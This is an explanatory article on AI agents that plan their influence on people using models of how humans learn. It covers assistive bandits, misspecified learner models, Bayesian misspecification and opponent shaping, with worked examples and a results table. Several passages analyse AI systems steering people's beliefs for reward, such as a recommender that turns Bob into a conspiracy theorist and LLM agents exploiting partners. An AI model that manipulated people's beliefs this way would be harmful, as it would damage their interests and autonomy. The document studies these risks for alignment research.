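# What happens when an agent that plans influence misjudges how people learn

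## How an agent plans through a model of human learning

Some machines choose their actions by predicting how a person will learn from them. A tutoring program picks the exercise that should leave a pupil better prepared for the next one, and a robot arm can push back against an operator's commands so that the operator learns sooner how heavy it is. Such a machine needs a learner model, which represents the person's update rule (how the person changes beliefs, estimates or habits after each experience) and how the person acts on what they have learned. Researchers in robotics and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, have built and analysed such agents. All of these agents plan with an approximation, because nobody knows the true rule. How people learn from reward is among the oldest questions in psychology, and Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in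 *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, still call it unsolved.

Suppose a robot helps someone organise a desk. The person is trying out layouts to find one that suits them, but has never thought to try one that would be better for their posture. The robot can set up that layout for a few days, at some inconvenience, and so change what the person chooses later, when the robot is no longer involved. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate a formal model in which a robot assists someone who is still learning what they like. The robot in the example practises planned influence, which means it picks actions partly for their predicted effect on what the person will later believe or do.

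### The planning problem

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, write the problem down in a form that covers most of the later work. Let $x_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ (how the desk stands) and $\theta_t$ the person's internal estimate (how good the person thinks each layout is). The agent plans over both together:

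$$s_t = (x_t, \theta_t)$$

The agent acts, the person acts, and the world moves on by ordinary physics. Then the person sees what happened and revises the estimate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f_L(\theta_0, x_{0:t+1}, u^H_{0:t})$$

Here $f_L$ is the update rule and $u^H$ stands for the person's actions. In this general form the rule may draw on the whole history, though many simple rules need only the current estimate and the latest outcome. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ (a plan that assigns an action $u^R$ to every state) with the highest expected total reward:

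$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, u^R_t, u^H_t)\Big]$$

Tian and colleagues assume that the person acts on the current estimate, choosing actions more often the better they look under that estimate, and does not try to anticipate the agent. Because the agent does not have $f_L$, it uses a substitute, $\hat f_L$, that Tian and colleagues fit to data.

Other formulations differ mainly in what $\theta$ includes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), it is a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), it includes the person's memory and cognitive limits, and the AI is penalized for each intervention but not for staying quiet. A static response model omits $\theta$, so the person reacts to the same agent behaviour in the same way on the first day and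 on the hundredth. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes earlier work of this kind, in which the person computes a best response to whatever the robot does.

### Why influence appears without anyone asking for it

This example uses invented numbers for the desk, with each day's comfort scored from 0 to 1. The old layout gives 0.5, and the person knows it. The new one gives 0.8, but the person guesses 0.3 and so never sets it up. Each time the robot rearranges the desk, the nuisance takes 0.4 off that day's score. A day of demonstration gives the robot 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get by doing nothing. Suppose its learner model predicts that after three such days the person will prefer the new layout and keep it without help. The three days lose 0.3 in total compared with doing nothing, and every later day gains 0.3. The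 plan breaks even on the fourth day and is ahead from the fifth.

The robot's reward counts only comfort and nuisance, not the person's estimate, and no designer told the robot to change anyone's mind. The estimate matters because the robot's action affects it and it affects the robot's reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, prove a general version of this for problems with a single decision. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an incentive to control a variable can arise if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the agent's utility. Whether the incentive is actually present depends on the numerical details of the problem. Their example is a system that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. Posts change opinions and opinions change clicks, so the system may have an incentive to control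 opinions.

The same diagram suggests a solution. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer affects the reward. For the desk robot, though, the equivalent change would remove the reason to demonstrate anything. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about tutoring systems and therapy chatbots, whose whole purpose may be to influence people in beneficial ways.

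Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction. A policy influences a person if the person's cognitive states would evolve differently under a policy that always does nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also compares with a baseline policy, and adds up the divergence over time so that a designer can cap it. The comparison does not show whether the influence is welcome. In one of Carroll and colleagues' toy problems, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob scores his first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets a higher total by influencing him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shortening the planning horizon does not always prevent harmful influence. Clickbait brings reward immediately and erodes trust later, so in that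 case the short-sighted system is the one that chooses the harmful influence.

### Bandit tasks and the rules people might follow

Much of the work on learner models uses bandit tasks, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A person chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, each with an average payoff that the person can discover only by trying it. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe the dilemma: the arm that has paid best so far is the safe choice, but only trying the others can reveal a better one. Regret measures how well someone handles it. It is the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start:

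$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen at time $t$. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use an example with two machines that pay out with probability 0.2 and 0.8, over 1,000 plays. Someone who picks at random loses 0.6 on half the plays, an expected regret of 300.

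A model of a person in such a task has a learning rule, which revises the person's estimates, and a choice rule, which turns those estimates into choices. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* separates the two, but several of the standard rules combine them.

An epsilon-greedy learner averages the past rewards of each arm and usually takes the arm with the best average. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ the learner picks an arm at random. Writing $\hat\mu_k$ for the average reward of arm $k$ so far:

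$$a_t = \arg\max_k \hat\mu_k \ \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon, \ \text{otherwise a random arm}$$

Win-stay-lose-shift needs no averages and almost no memory. The person repeats the last choice if it paid and moves to another arm if it did not:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t \ \text{if } r_t = 1, \ \text{otherwise a different arm}$$

The error-correction rule, which psychologists know as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, keeps an estimate $Q_k$ for each arm and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far:

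$$Q_k \leftarrow Q_k + \alpha\,(r_t - Q_k)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ only the latest reward counts, while at a small $\alpha$ the person learns slowly because each reward changes the estimate only a little. If $\alpha$ equals one divided by the number of tries so far, the rule gives the plain average. Modellers often pair this learning rule with a "softmax" choice rule, under which the person picks arm $k$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_k)$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more often the person picks the arm that looks best.

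Bayesian updating replaces the single estimate with a probability for every possible value. After an observation $o$, each value gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what happened:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_t \mid \theta)\, b_t(\theta)$$

For an arm that either gives a reward or does not, a Bayesian learner only needs to count successes and failures. It therefore distinguishes an arm that succeeded 400 times in 1,000 from one that succeeded twice in five, although both have rewarded 40% of tries.

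Thompson sampling is a choice rule that uses this distinction. For each arm the learner draws one plausible payoff from the current beliefs, then takes the arm with the highest draw:

$$\tilde\theta_k \sim b_t(\theta_k), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_k \tilde\theta_k$$

Russo and colleagues describe a case with three arms. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A Thompson sampler picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It sometimes picks the third arm because that arm has barely been tested and might be the best. A purely greedy learner would stay with the first arm and probably never find out whether the third was better.

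### Four ways to get the learner wrong

An agent may assume that a learner already knows which option is best. In the usual version of this assumption, the person is noisily optimal, missing the best option only by random error. An epsilon-greedy learner also takes one favoured arm most of the time, but it is the arm that has looked best so far, which may not be the best one. A desk robot that makes this mistake sees the old layout every morning and concludes that the person prefers it. It also has no reason to demonstrate anything, because in its model the person has nothing left to learn.

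An agent may allow for learning but assume the wrong family of learning rule. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally defines a model as misspecified when the true process lies outside the set of processes the model can represent or approximate arbitrarily closely. Suppose the robot assumes error correction, but the person ignores small surprises, like the "threshold" learners that Tian and colleagues simulate. The person learns at a rate of 0.2, and only when the day's comfort differs from their estimate by more than 0.45. The first day in the new layout produces a surprise of 0.5, which raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.4. The next day's surprise is only 0.4, so the estimate stays at 0.4, below the old layout's 0.5, however long the demonstration lasts. With any learning rate above zero, the error-correction model predicts that enough repetition will succeed, so adjusting the rate can't fix the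 model.

If an agent uses the right family of learning models but a wrong parameter, it plans the right kind of influence but too much or too little of it. The robot predicted that three days would be enough because it assumed a learning rate of 0.2, which takes the person's estimate from 0.3 to 0.54. If the person's true rate is 0.05, three days take the estimate only to 0.37, and the person goes back to the old layout, so the demonstrations have no lasting effect. Ten days would have worked. Whether an error is in the parameter or the family depends on how broadly the modeller defines the family. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* includes models with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. An agent whose model has two rates can represent a person who learns this way once it finds the right values, but an agent whose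 model has only one rate cannot.

A person's learning rule may also change while the agent is relying on it. Someone might experiment freely for a fortnight and then settle into a habit, with their learning rate falling from 0.2 to 0.02. A model fitted to the first fortnight could be exactly right about that period, but if the robot waits until the person is less busy and the habit has formed by then, a demonstration that would have taken three days will take twenty-six. Bond, Dunovan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic decision policy reconfiguration under outcome uncertainty*, designed a two-armed bandit task to study this kind of shift, varying how clearly one arm beats the other and how reliable the outcomes are.

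### Forecasting and planning with the same wrong model

A forecaster with the robot's mistaken learning rate of 0.2 would still correctly predict, every day, which layout the person will use tomorrow. Left alone, the person never tries the new layout, so their estimate of it never changes and the learning rate doesn't affect the forecast. But when the planner uses the same model to pick an intervention, its plan fails. Months of accurate forecasts would not have revealed the error, because it concerns what happens after an action that nobody had yet taken.

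Model errors also affect planning more than forecasting for a more general reason. Write the predicted value of an action as its true value plus an error, $\hat v(a) = v(a) + e(a)$. A forecaster evaluates whatever actions happen to occur, so it gets the model's typical error. A planner picks the action with the highest $\hat v(a)$, which can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. So even when the errors average zero across all actions, the error on the chosen action tends to be positive.

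Suppose the robot can choose from a hundred layouts. Its model is right about ninety-nine of them, the best of which would gain the person 6 points over the month. The model predicts a gain of 10 points for the remaining layout, but the person would actually lose 5. The error averages only 0.15 points across the hundred layouts, yet the planner always chooses the bad layout and leaves the person 11 points worse off than the best one would have. Underrating a good layout does less immediate damage, because the planner takes the next best instead.

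Underrating can last longer, however. Russo and colleagues describe a greedy chooser that happens to win twice on a mediocre arm. The other arms keep their starting estimate of 0.5, the mediocre arm keeps yielding more than that, and the chooser never learns that a better one exists. A planner that always acts on its current learner model can get stuck in the same way, because its actions determine what it observes about the person. *Epistemic Traps* builds its formal framework around this loop. The agent adopts the beliefs in its model class that best fit the evidence, acts optimally on them, and so produces its next evidence. If the class does not contain the true rule, more data can only lead the agent to the wrong model that best fits the situations its own behaviour has produced.

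An agent can still plan well with a wrong model if the model ranks actions correctly. A model that doubles the value of every action keeps them in the right order, so it doesn't harm planning when interventions have no drawbacks, although its forecasts would be badly wrong. When interventions do have drawbacks, as in the desk example and in *More Than Irrational*, the size of the predicted effect also matters, because it determines whether the agent should intervene at all.

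## Theory of how a wrong learning rule turns help into harm

A robot that carried out every choice its user made would leave the user as well off as they would be without it. The robot can do harm only when it overrules the user, and whether overruling helps depends on its model of how the user learns. Chan and colleagues study this in the assistive multi-armed bandit, the formal model behind the desk example. In each round, the user suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The user then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave. The robot never sees the rewards, so it can learn about them only from the user's suggestions.

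### Copying the usual choice

The easiest person to assist is one who is noisily optimal. Let $f_i$ be the fixed probability that this person suggests arm $i$ in any round, with the best arm $j^*$ the likeliest. The robot can simply pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds $T$ the pair play:

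$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \ne j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

If there are two arms, the person picks the better one 90% of the time, and the worse one pays 0.2 less, the limit is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The pair's expected total loss is then at most half a point, even over a million rounds. Nobody who has to discover the payoffs by trial can match that, because a standard result in bandit theory is that any learner's regret must, for some payoffs, grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

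The same copying rule can fail forever when the person is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy person, who always suggests the arm with the best average so far, choosing between one arm of known value and one of unknown value. If the person suggests the known arm and the robot pulls it, the person learns nothing from the pull. The person therefore suggests the known arm again, and its lead in the count of suggestions grows. Both then stay with the known arm forever, and with positive probability this happens when the unknown arm is better. However, a purely greedy person could get stuck this way alone, so the proof shows the robot failing to help. Showing that the robot does harm requires a person who explores a little.

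Here is such a case, with invented numbers. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the person knows this. The other gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, but the person does not know this. The person is epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and tries the unknown arm first. The robot assumes the person is noisily optimal and treats their exploration as error. It pulls the arm the person has suggested most often so far, and follows the latest suggestion if there is a tie.

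With probability 0.3 the first try pays nothing. The unknown arm's average is now 0, so in each later round the person suggests the known arm with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Two such suggestions in a row put the known arm ahead, and after that the unknown arm gets another pull only if its suggestions catch up. With odds of 19 to 1 against it in every round, the chance that it ever does is 1/19. So after a bad first try, the probability that the pair never return to the unknown arm is

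$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times \tfrac{18}{19} \approx 0.855$$

Multiplying this by the 0.3 chance of the bad first try gives about 0.26, or roughly a quarter of all histories. Other runs of bad luck can end the same way, so the full probability is somewhat higher.

In these histories, the person and the robot earn 0.5 a round forever. Alone, the person would have retried the unknown arm about once every 20 rounds, discovered its value, and ended up earning 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.69 a round on average. The robot overrules the choices that would have corrected the person's mistake because its model allows no explanation for them except error.

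Chan and colleagues repair the copying rule with scheduled exploration. The robot reserves certain rounds for each arm and pulls it then, whatever the person suggests. The reserved rounds never stop, but they become rarer. If the robot reserves rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, exploration takes up 10% of the first hundred rounds and 0.1% of the first million. In all other rounds, the robot pulls the most-suggested arm. The repaired rule is consistent, meaning that its average regret per round goes to zero, provided that the person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

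In the example, if the robot reserves these rounds for the unknown arm, the pulls in rounds 4 and 9 both pay with probability 0.49. When they do, the arm's average rises to 2/3, the person starts suggesting it, and about eight rounds later it overtakes the known arm in the count. If those pulls do not pay, later ones have the same effect more slowly. Once the better arm leads, ignoring rare suggestions starts to help, raising the pair's earnings outside the reserved rounds from 0.69 to 0.7.

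The guarantee concerns the long run and sets no limit on how long recovery takes. Its condition also excludes some update rules that psychologists consider plausible. For example, a win-stay-lose-shift learner keeps no averages. An error-correction learner with a constant learning rate keeps following recent rewards, so this person may not favour the arm with the best average.

### What the suggestions have to reveal

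Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor way to play alone. On the earlier pair of machines, which pay out with probability 0.2 and 0.8, the person switches after a fifth of their plays on the good machine and four fifths of their plays on the bad one. They therefore spend 80% of their time on the good machine and lose 120 points over 1,000 plays compared with always playing it. The loss grows in proportion to the number of plays because the person never settles on one machine.

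Yet Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help this person achieve the lowest regret that any bandit player could. The person suggests the arm the robot just pulled exactly when it paid, so the robot can reconstruct every payoff from the suggestions. It can then run the best available bandit algorithm on those payoffs instead of following the person's advice. The robot could do just as well with a person who always suggested arm 0 after a loss and arm 1 after a win, so a person can be easy to assist without learning anything or being good at the task.

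A robot can easily help someone who stays with a slot machine after a win and switches after a loss, but only if it interprets those choices correctly. If it assumed that the person switched after a win and stayed after a loss, it would record every win as a loss and every loss as a win. Even with an excellent algorithm, it would then settle on the worse machine.

Chan and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the suggestions must reveal. If the robot pulls a wrong arm in round $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$, and there are $N$ arms, then the suggestions up to that round must carry at least this many bits of information about which arm is best:

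$$I(j^*; h_1, \dots, h_t) \ge (1 - f(t)) \log_2 N - 1$$

The person's suggestions must carry a minimum amount of information about what they have seen. With 16 arms and a 10% chance of error, this bound is 2.6 bits. With two arms it is never above zero, so it only imposes a requirement when there are many options. What the person sees depends on which arms the robot pulls. If the robot always pulls the arm it currently thinks is best, the person has nothing to report about the other arms.

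A good learner can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) consider an observer who watches someone play a bandit task and estimates the payoffs from the choices alone. They prove that how much the player explores limits how accurate the estimates can be. A player who quickly abandons a bad arm leaves little evidence of how bad it was.

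In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study an observer that tries to infer how much better the learner *believes* one arm to be than another, without knowing the learner's exact rule. They bound the observer's error in terms of how badly it estimates the learner's choice probabilities and how far the learner's real rule is from the reference rule the observer uses to interpret those probabilities.

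In one version of Petriconi and colleagues' reference rule, based on the normal distribution, a small error in estimating how often the learner picks the favourite matters much more when the learner almost always picks it. If the learner is equally uncertain about two arms and picks the favourite 50.9% of the time, an observer who estimates 50% misjudges the gap between the arms by about 0.05 standard deviations of the learner's uncertainty. If the true figure is 99.9% and the observer estimates 99%, the error in the gap is 1.5 standard deviations. Petriconi and colleagues therefore restrict the inference to rounds in which the learner is still exploring. A learner who has settled on an arm chooses it whatever the last payoff was, so the choice doesn't reveal that payoff. Someone who plays win-stay-lose-shift with two arms is also entirely predictable, given the last payoff, but each of their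 choices reveals it.

Some of the strongest recent guarantees for assistants avoid the problem of how people learn what they want by assuming that they already know. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), the person observes their own preference in every round, while the assistant sees the person's action and then the reward. The pair can efficiently reach about 63% of what the best joint policy would earn, with a shortfall per round that vanishes over time. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design. The assistant can't be wrong about the person's update rule because the algorithm prescribes it.

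### Steering with too much confidence

The robot in the bandit example did harm by ignoring learning. An agent can also do harm by expecting too much of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can pay 1 per round to demonstrate a new routine. The person's estimate of the routine starts at 0, and each paid round closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining gap to 1, so that after $n$ rounds

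$$q_n = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$$

The person adopts the routine once the estimate reaches 0.8, and adoption is worth 10.

The agent assumes $\alpha = 0.5$, so it expects the estimate to rise to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which would make three rounds enough and give a profit of 10 − 3 = 7. But $\alpha$ is actually 0.1, and after three rounds the estimate has reached only 0.27 and the person has adopted nothing. The agent loses 3 if it stops there, or 6 if it continues until the person adopts, which takes sixteen rounds. The best plan at the true rate was to do nothing, since the demonstrations break even only at a rate of about 0.15.

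An agent that observes only whether the person adopts gets no warning until it has used its whole budget. Both rates predict no adoption after the first or second round, and their predictions first differ after the third. A large prize does not protect the agent either, because the prize made the plan look attractive. When each round burdens the person, as the nuisance of a rearranged desk does, the person bears the loss.

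### Growing sure of the least bad candidate

An agent could try to guard against misjudging how a person learns by giving each of several candidate learner models a probability and revising these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. This works well under realizability, the assumption that the person's true update rule is among the candidates. If the true rule is not among them, the probabilities still have to add up to one, so evidence against one wrong candidate raises the probability of another.

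Consider a robot with just two accounts of how someone chooses a desk layout each morning. In one, the person repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.5, and in the other with probability 0.9. The true figure is 0.6. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees 12 repeats in 20 mornings. The odds in favour of the 0.5 account are then

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{12} \left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{8} \approx 338$$

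The robot is 99.7% sure of something false, and after 2,000 mornings with 1,200 repeats it has practically no doubt left. Yet the account it favours predicts 1,000 repeats, give or take 22. Anyone who compared that prediction with the count would reject the account immediately, but Bayes' rule only compares the candidate accounts with each other.

Statisticians have understood this behaviour since the 1960s. They measure how badly a candidate $q$ describes a true distribution $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

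$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each observation shifts the log odds between two candidates, on average, by the difference between their divergences. In the desk example these are 0.02 and 0.31, so the 0.5 account gains an average of 0.29 every morning while the robot keeps watching. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the probability ends up on a limited set of candidates. The set may have more than one member, and the probabilities within it may never settle. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the probability gathers on a single candidate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a much wider range of models that the probability gathers around the candidates with the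 smallest divergence from the truth.

As with the desk robot's accurate forecasts, a good fit to past behaviour does not make the winning candidate safe to plan with.

Kleijn and van der Vaart assume independent observations from one fixed source, whereas a planning agent's actions determine what it observes next. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out the consequences for an agent with two wrong models and two actions. The agent uses Thompson sampling: each time, it draws one of the models and acts on it. If one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, the agent becomes sure of that model. If each model fits better than the other when the agent acts on it, the agent becomes sure of one of them, and which one depends on chance. If each fits worse than the other when the agent acts on it, the agent keeps switching between them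 indefinitely.

An example is a firm with two models of demand. A high price is best under one and a low price under the other. In the locking case the firm may charge the wrong price forever, while in the switching case it keeps changing its prices even though demand stays the same. Both can produce regret that grows in proportion to time.

Dai and colleagues' models describe payoffs, but a robot's candidate models of how a person learns could form the same loops. Suppose the robot gives demonstrations when it believes the person learns quickly and leaves them alone when it believes their habits are fixed. If demonstrations have disappointing results but the person keeps changing their routine when left alone, acting on each belief produces evidence for the other, and the robot will alternate between intervening and withdrawing.

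### Which wrong assumption is safer

An agent that can't be sure of its model may still be able to choose the less dangerous mistake. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines one such choice, in which a robot has to infer a goal from the behaviour of a person who knows it. A literal person simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person picks actions that will inform a robot that takes behaviour literally. The robot has to assume that the person is one or the other.

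In one example, a robot needs to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot, initially undecided, sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3, but if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. When the person is actually literal and just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic assumption has made the robot certain on very weak evidence.

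Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in any task where person and robot share the same payoff $U$. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and the pedagogic person, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the robots that assume them:

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $R_0$ is by definition the best response to $H_0$. The middle one holds because teaching is, by assumption, an improvement, so a pedagogic person does at least as well with $R_0$ as a literal person does. The last holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

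The literal robot is safer in that its worst case is better. But the ranking does not settle which robot to build, because it gives the order of the payoffs without saying how far apart they are. Suppose the four payoffs, from left to right, are 3.9, 4, 5 and 10. If both kinds of people are equally common, the pedagogic robot averages 6.95 and the literal robot 4.5.

Data from real people favour the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or costly. The experimenters told some of them that another person would learn from watching. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was less accurate at inferring the safe colours when people weren't teaching than the literal robot was when they were. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate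 than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is partly because only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which is still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

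Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan use a small constructed dataset of nine actions and the goals behind them to show how this can happen. One model of the person assigns the observed actions four times the probability that the other does. But when the models are used to infer the goals from the actions, the better predictor assigns the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while the other assigns them 0.148. Choosing a learner model by how well it predicts behaviour can therefore leave an agent worse at inferring what the person wants.

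### When both sides try to steer

In all these cases only the agent plans influence, but its partner might be doing the same. Researchers have studied this mostly with pairs of learning algorithms, starting from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017). The method, LOLA, applies to any partner, although its designers call the other player an opponent.

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ now stand for the settings that determine how each player acts, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ for their expected returns. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its own settings to raise its own return and treats the other player as fixed. A LOLA player instead maximises the return it will get after the partner's next learning step, which it predicts by assuming that the partner is naive:

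$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the partner's assumed learning rate. For small steps, this adds a look-ahead term to the player's own update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The second gradient product measures how a change in player 1's behaviour would redirect player 2's learning. The factor in front of it measures how much player 1 would gain from this redirection. Player 1's step size is $\delta$.

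Foerster and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting almost constantly and got −1.98 a round. When a LOLA player was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA player got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, so influence based on a correct model of the partner helped both. Two LOLA players each wrongly assumed the other was naive, but the mistake did no harm. They got about −1.05 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

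The same mistake is costly in a game that Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) constructed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and choose how hard to pedal forwards, $x$ and $y$. Each wants to minimise a loss:

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

Pedalling against each other raises both riders' losses, but each rider prefers to pedal forwards. Naive learners come to rest where $x + y = 1$, with an average loss of zero. A LOLA rider predicts that if it pedals one unit harder, its partner's next step will be smaller by twice the learning rate, so it underestimates the loss from pedalling harder. Because both riders reason this way, neither yields, and at a learning rate of 0.1 they come to rest where $x + y = 4/3$, with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

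One way to avoid it is a method called LookAhead, which also predicts the partner's next step but treats that step as given and so makes no attempt to change it. LookAhead reaches the proper resting points, but in the prisoner's dilemma its players mostly defect. Letcher and colleagues combine the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\xi_0 - p\,\alpha\,\chi)$$

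Here $\xi_0$ is the LookAhead direction, $\chi$ is the term meant to influence the partner, and $p$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the algorithm resets at every step. If the influence term opposes $\xi_0$, the algorithm lowers $p$ until the combined step no longer does. It also shrinks $p$ towards zero near a resting point. Letcher and colleagues prove that players who start near a stable resting point converge to it if their steps are small enough. In the tandem game the average loss returned to zero, and in the prisoner's dilemma players using the method cooperated as well as players using LOLA did.

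The false learner model accounts for only some of the instability in the tandem game, though researchers at first blamed it for the failure. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *COLA* by training pairs of update rules in which each player correctly anticipates the other's attempt at influence. These pairs converged over a wider range of assumed learning rates than LOLA did, but they still failed to keep the game's proper resting points. The rest of the instability comes from two players steering each other, even when both predict correctly.

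Basic LOLA also requires access to its partner's internal settings. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens when players must estimate these settings from observed moves, using a game where cooperating means collecting coins of one's own colour. The share of such coins fell from about 80% to 60%. Later methods require less information about the partner. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that, once trained, uses only the player's own experience and payoffs. It had the highest average score in a tournament against established methods. Its designers still had to choose the training partners. At first, 40% were copies of the rule, 40% were naive learners, and the rest were players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Lee and colleagues later added opponents trained to exploit the rule.

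Testing an agent against varied partners does not necessarily mean that those partners learn in different ways. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents built on language models exploited every partner they met in three repeated games, but the partners in that test had different starting policies and the same update rule.

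## Simulations that plant an error in the learner model

When a robot fails to help a real person, researchers can't easily tell how much of the failure comes from a false learner model, because nobody knows the person's true update rule. In a simulation, the researchers write that rule themselves. They can train a robot to assist one simulated learner, pair it with a second learner who follows a different rule, and compare the result with what the second learner earns alone.

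### Swapping one learner for another

Chan and colleagues ran this test on the assistive bandit, with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gives 1 point or 0, and its chance of giving a point is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best of four such arms gives 0.8 points a round on average, so always choosing it would earn about 40 points, while choosing at random would earn 25.

The experiment used six simulated people. Four follow rules described earlier: epsilon-greedy (which chooses randomly in 10% of rounds), win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and noisily optimal choice. The other two are more elaborate. An upper-credible-limit learner favours arms that might give high rewards, but chooses with some randomness. Researchers have used this rule to model how people play bandit tasks. A Gittins-index learner scores each arm by combining its likely reward with the value of learning more about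 it. This strategy is optimal for an endless task in which later rewards count for less.

For each of the six, Chan and colleagues trained a robot, which was a neural network, over 100 batches of 5,000 simulated games. The training program used the rewards to improve the robot, but the robot still never saw them. They then paired every robot with every person. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

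| Actual person | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
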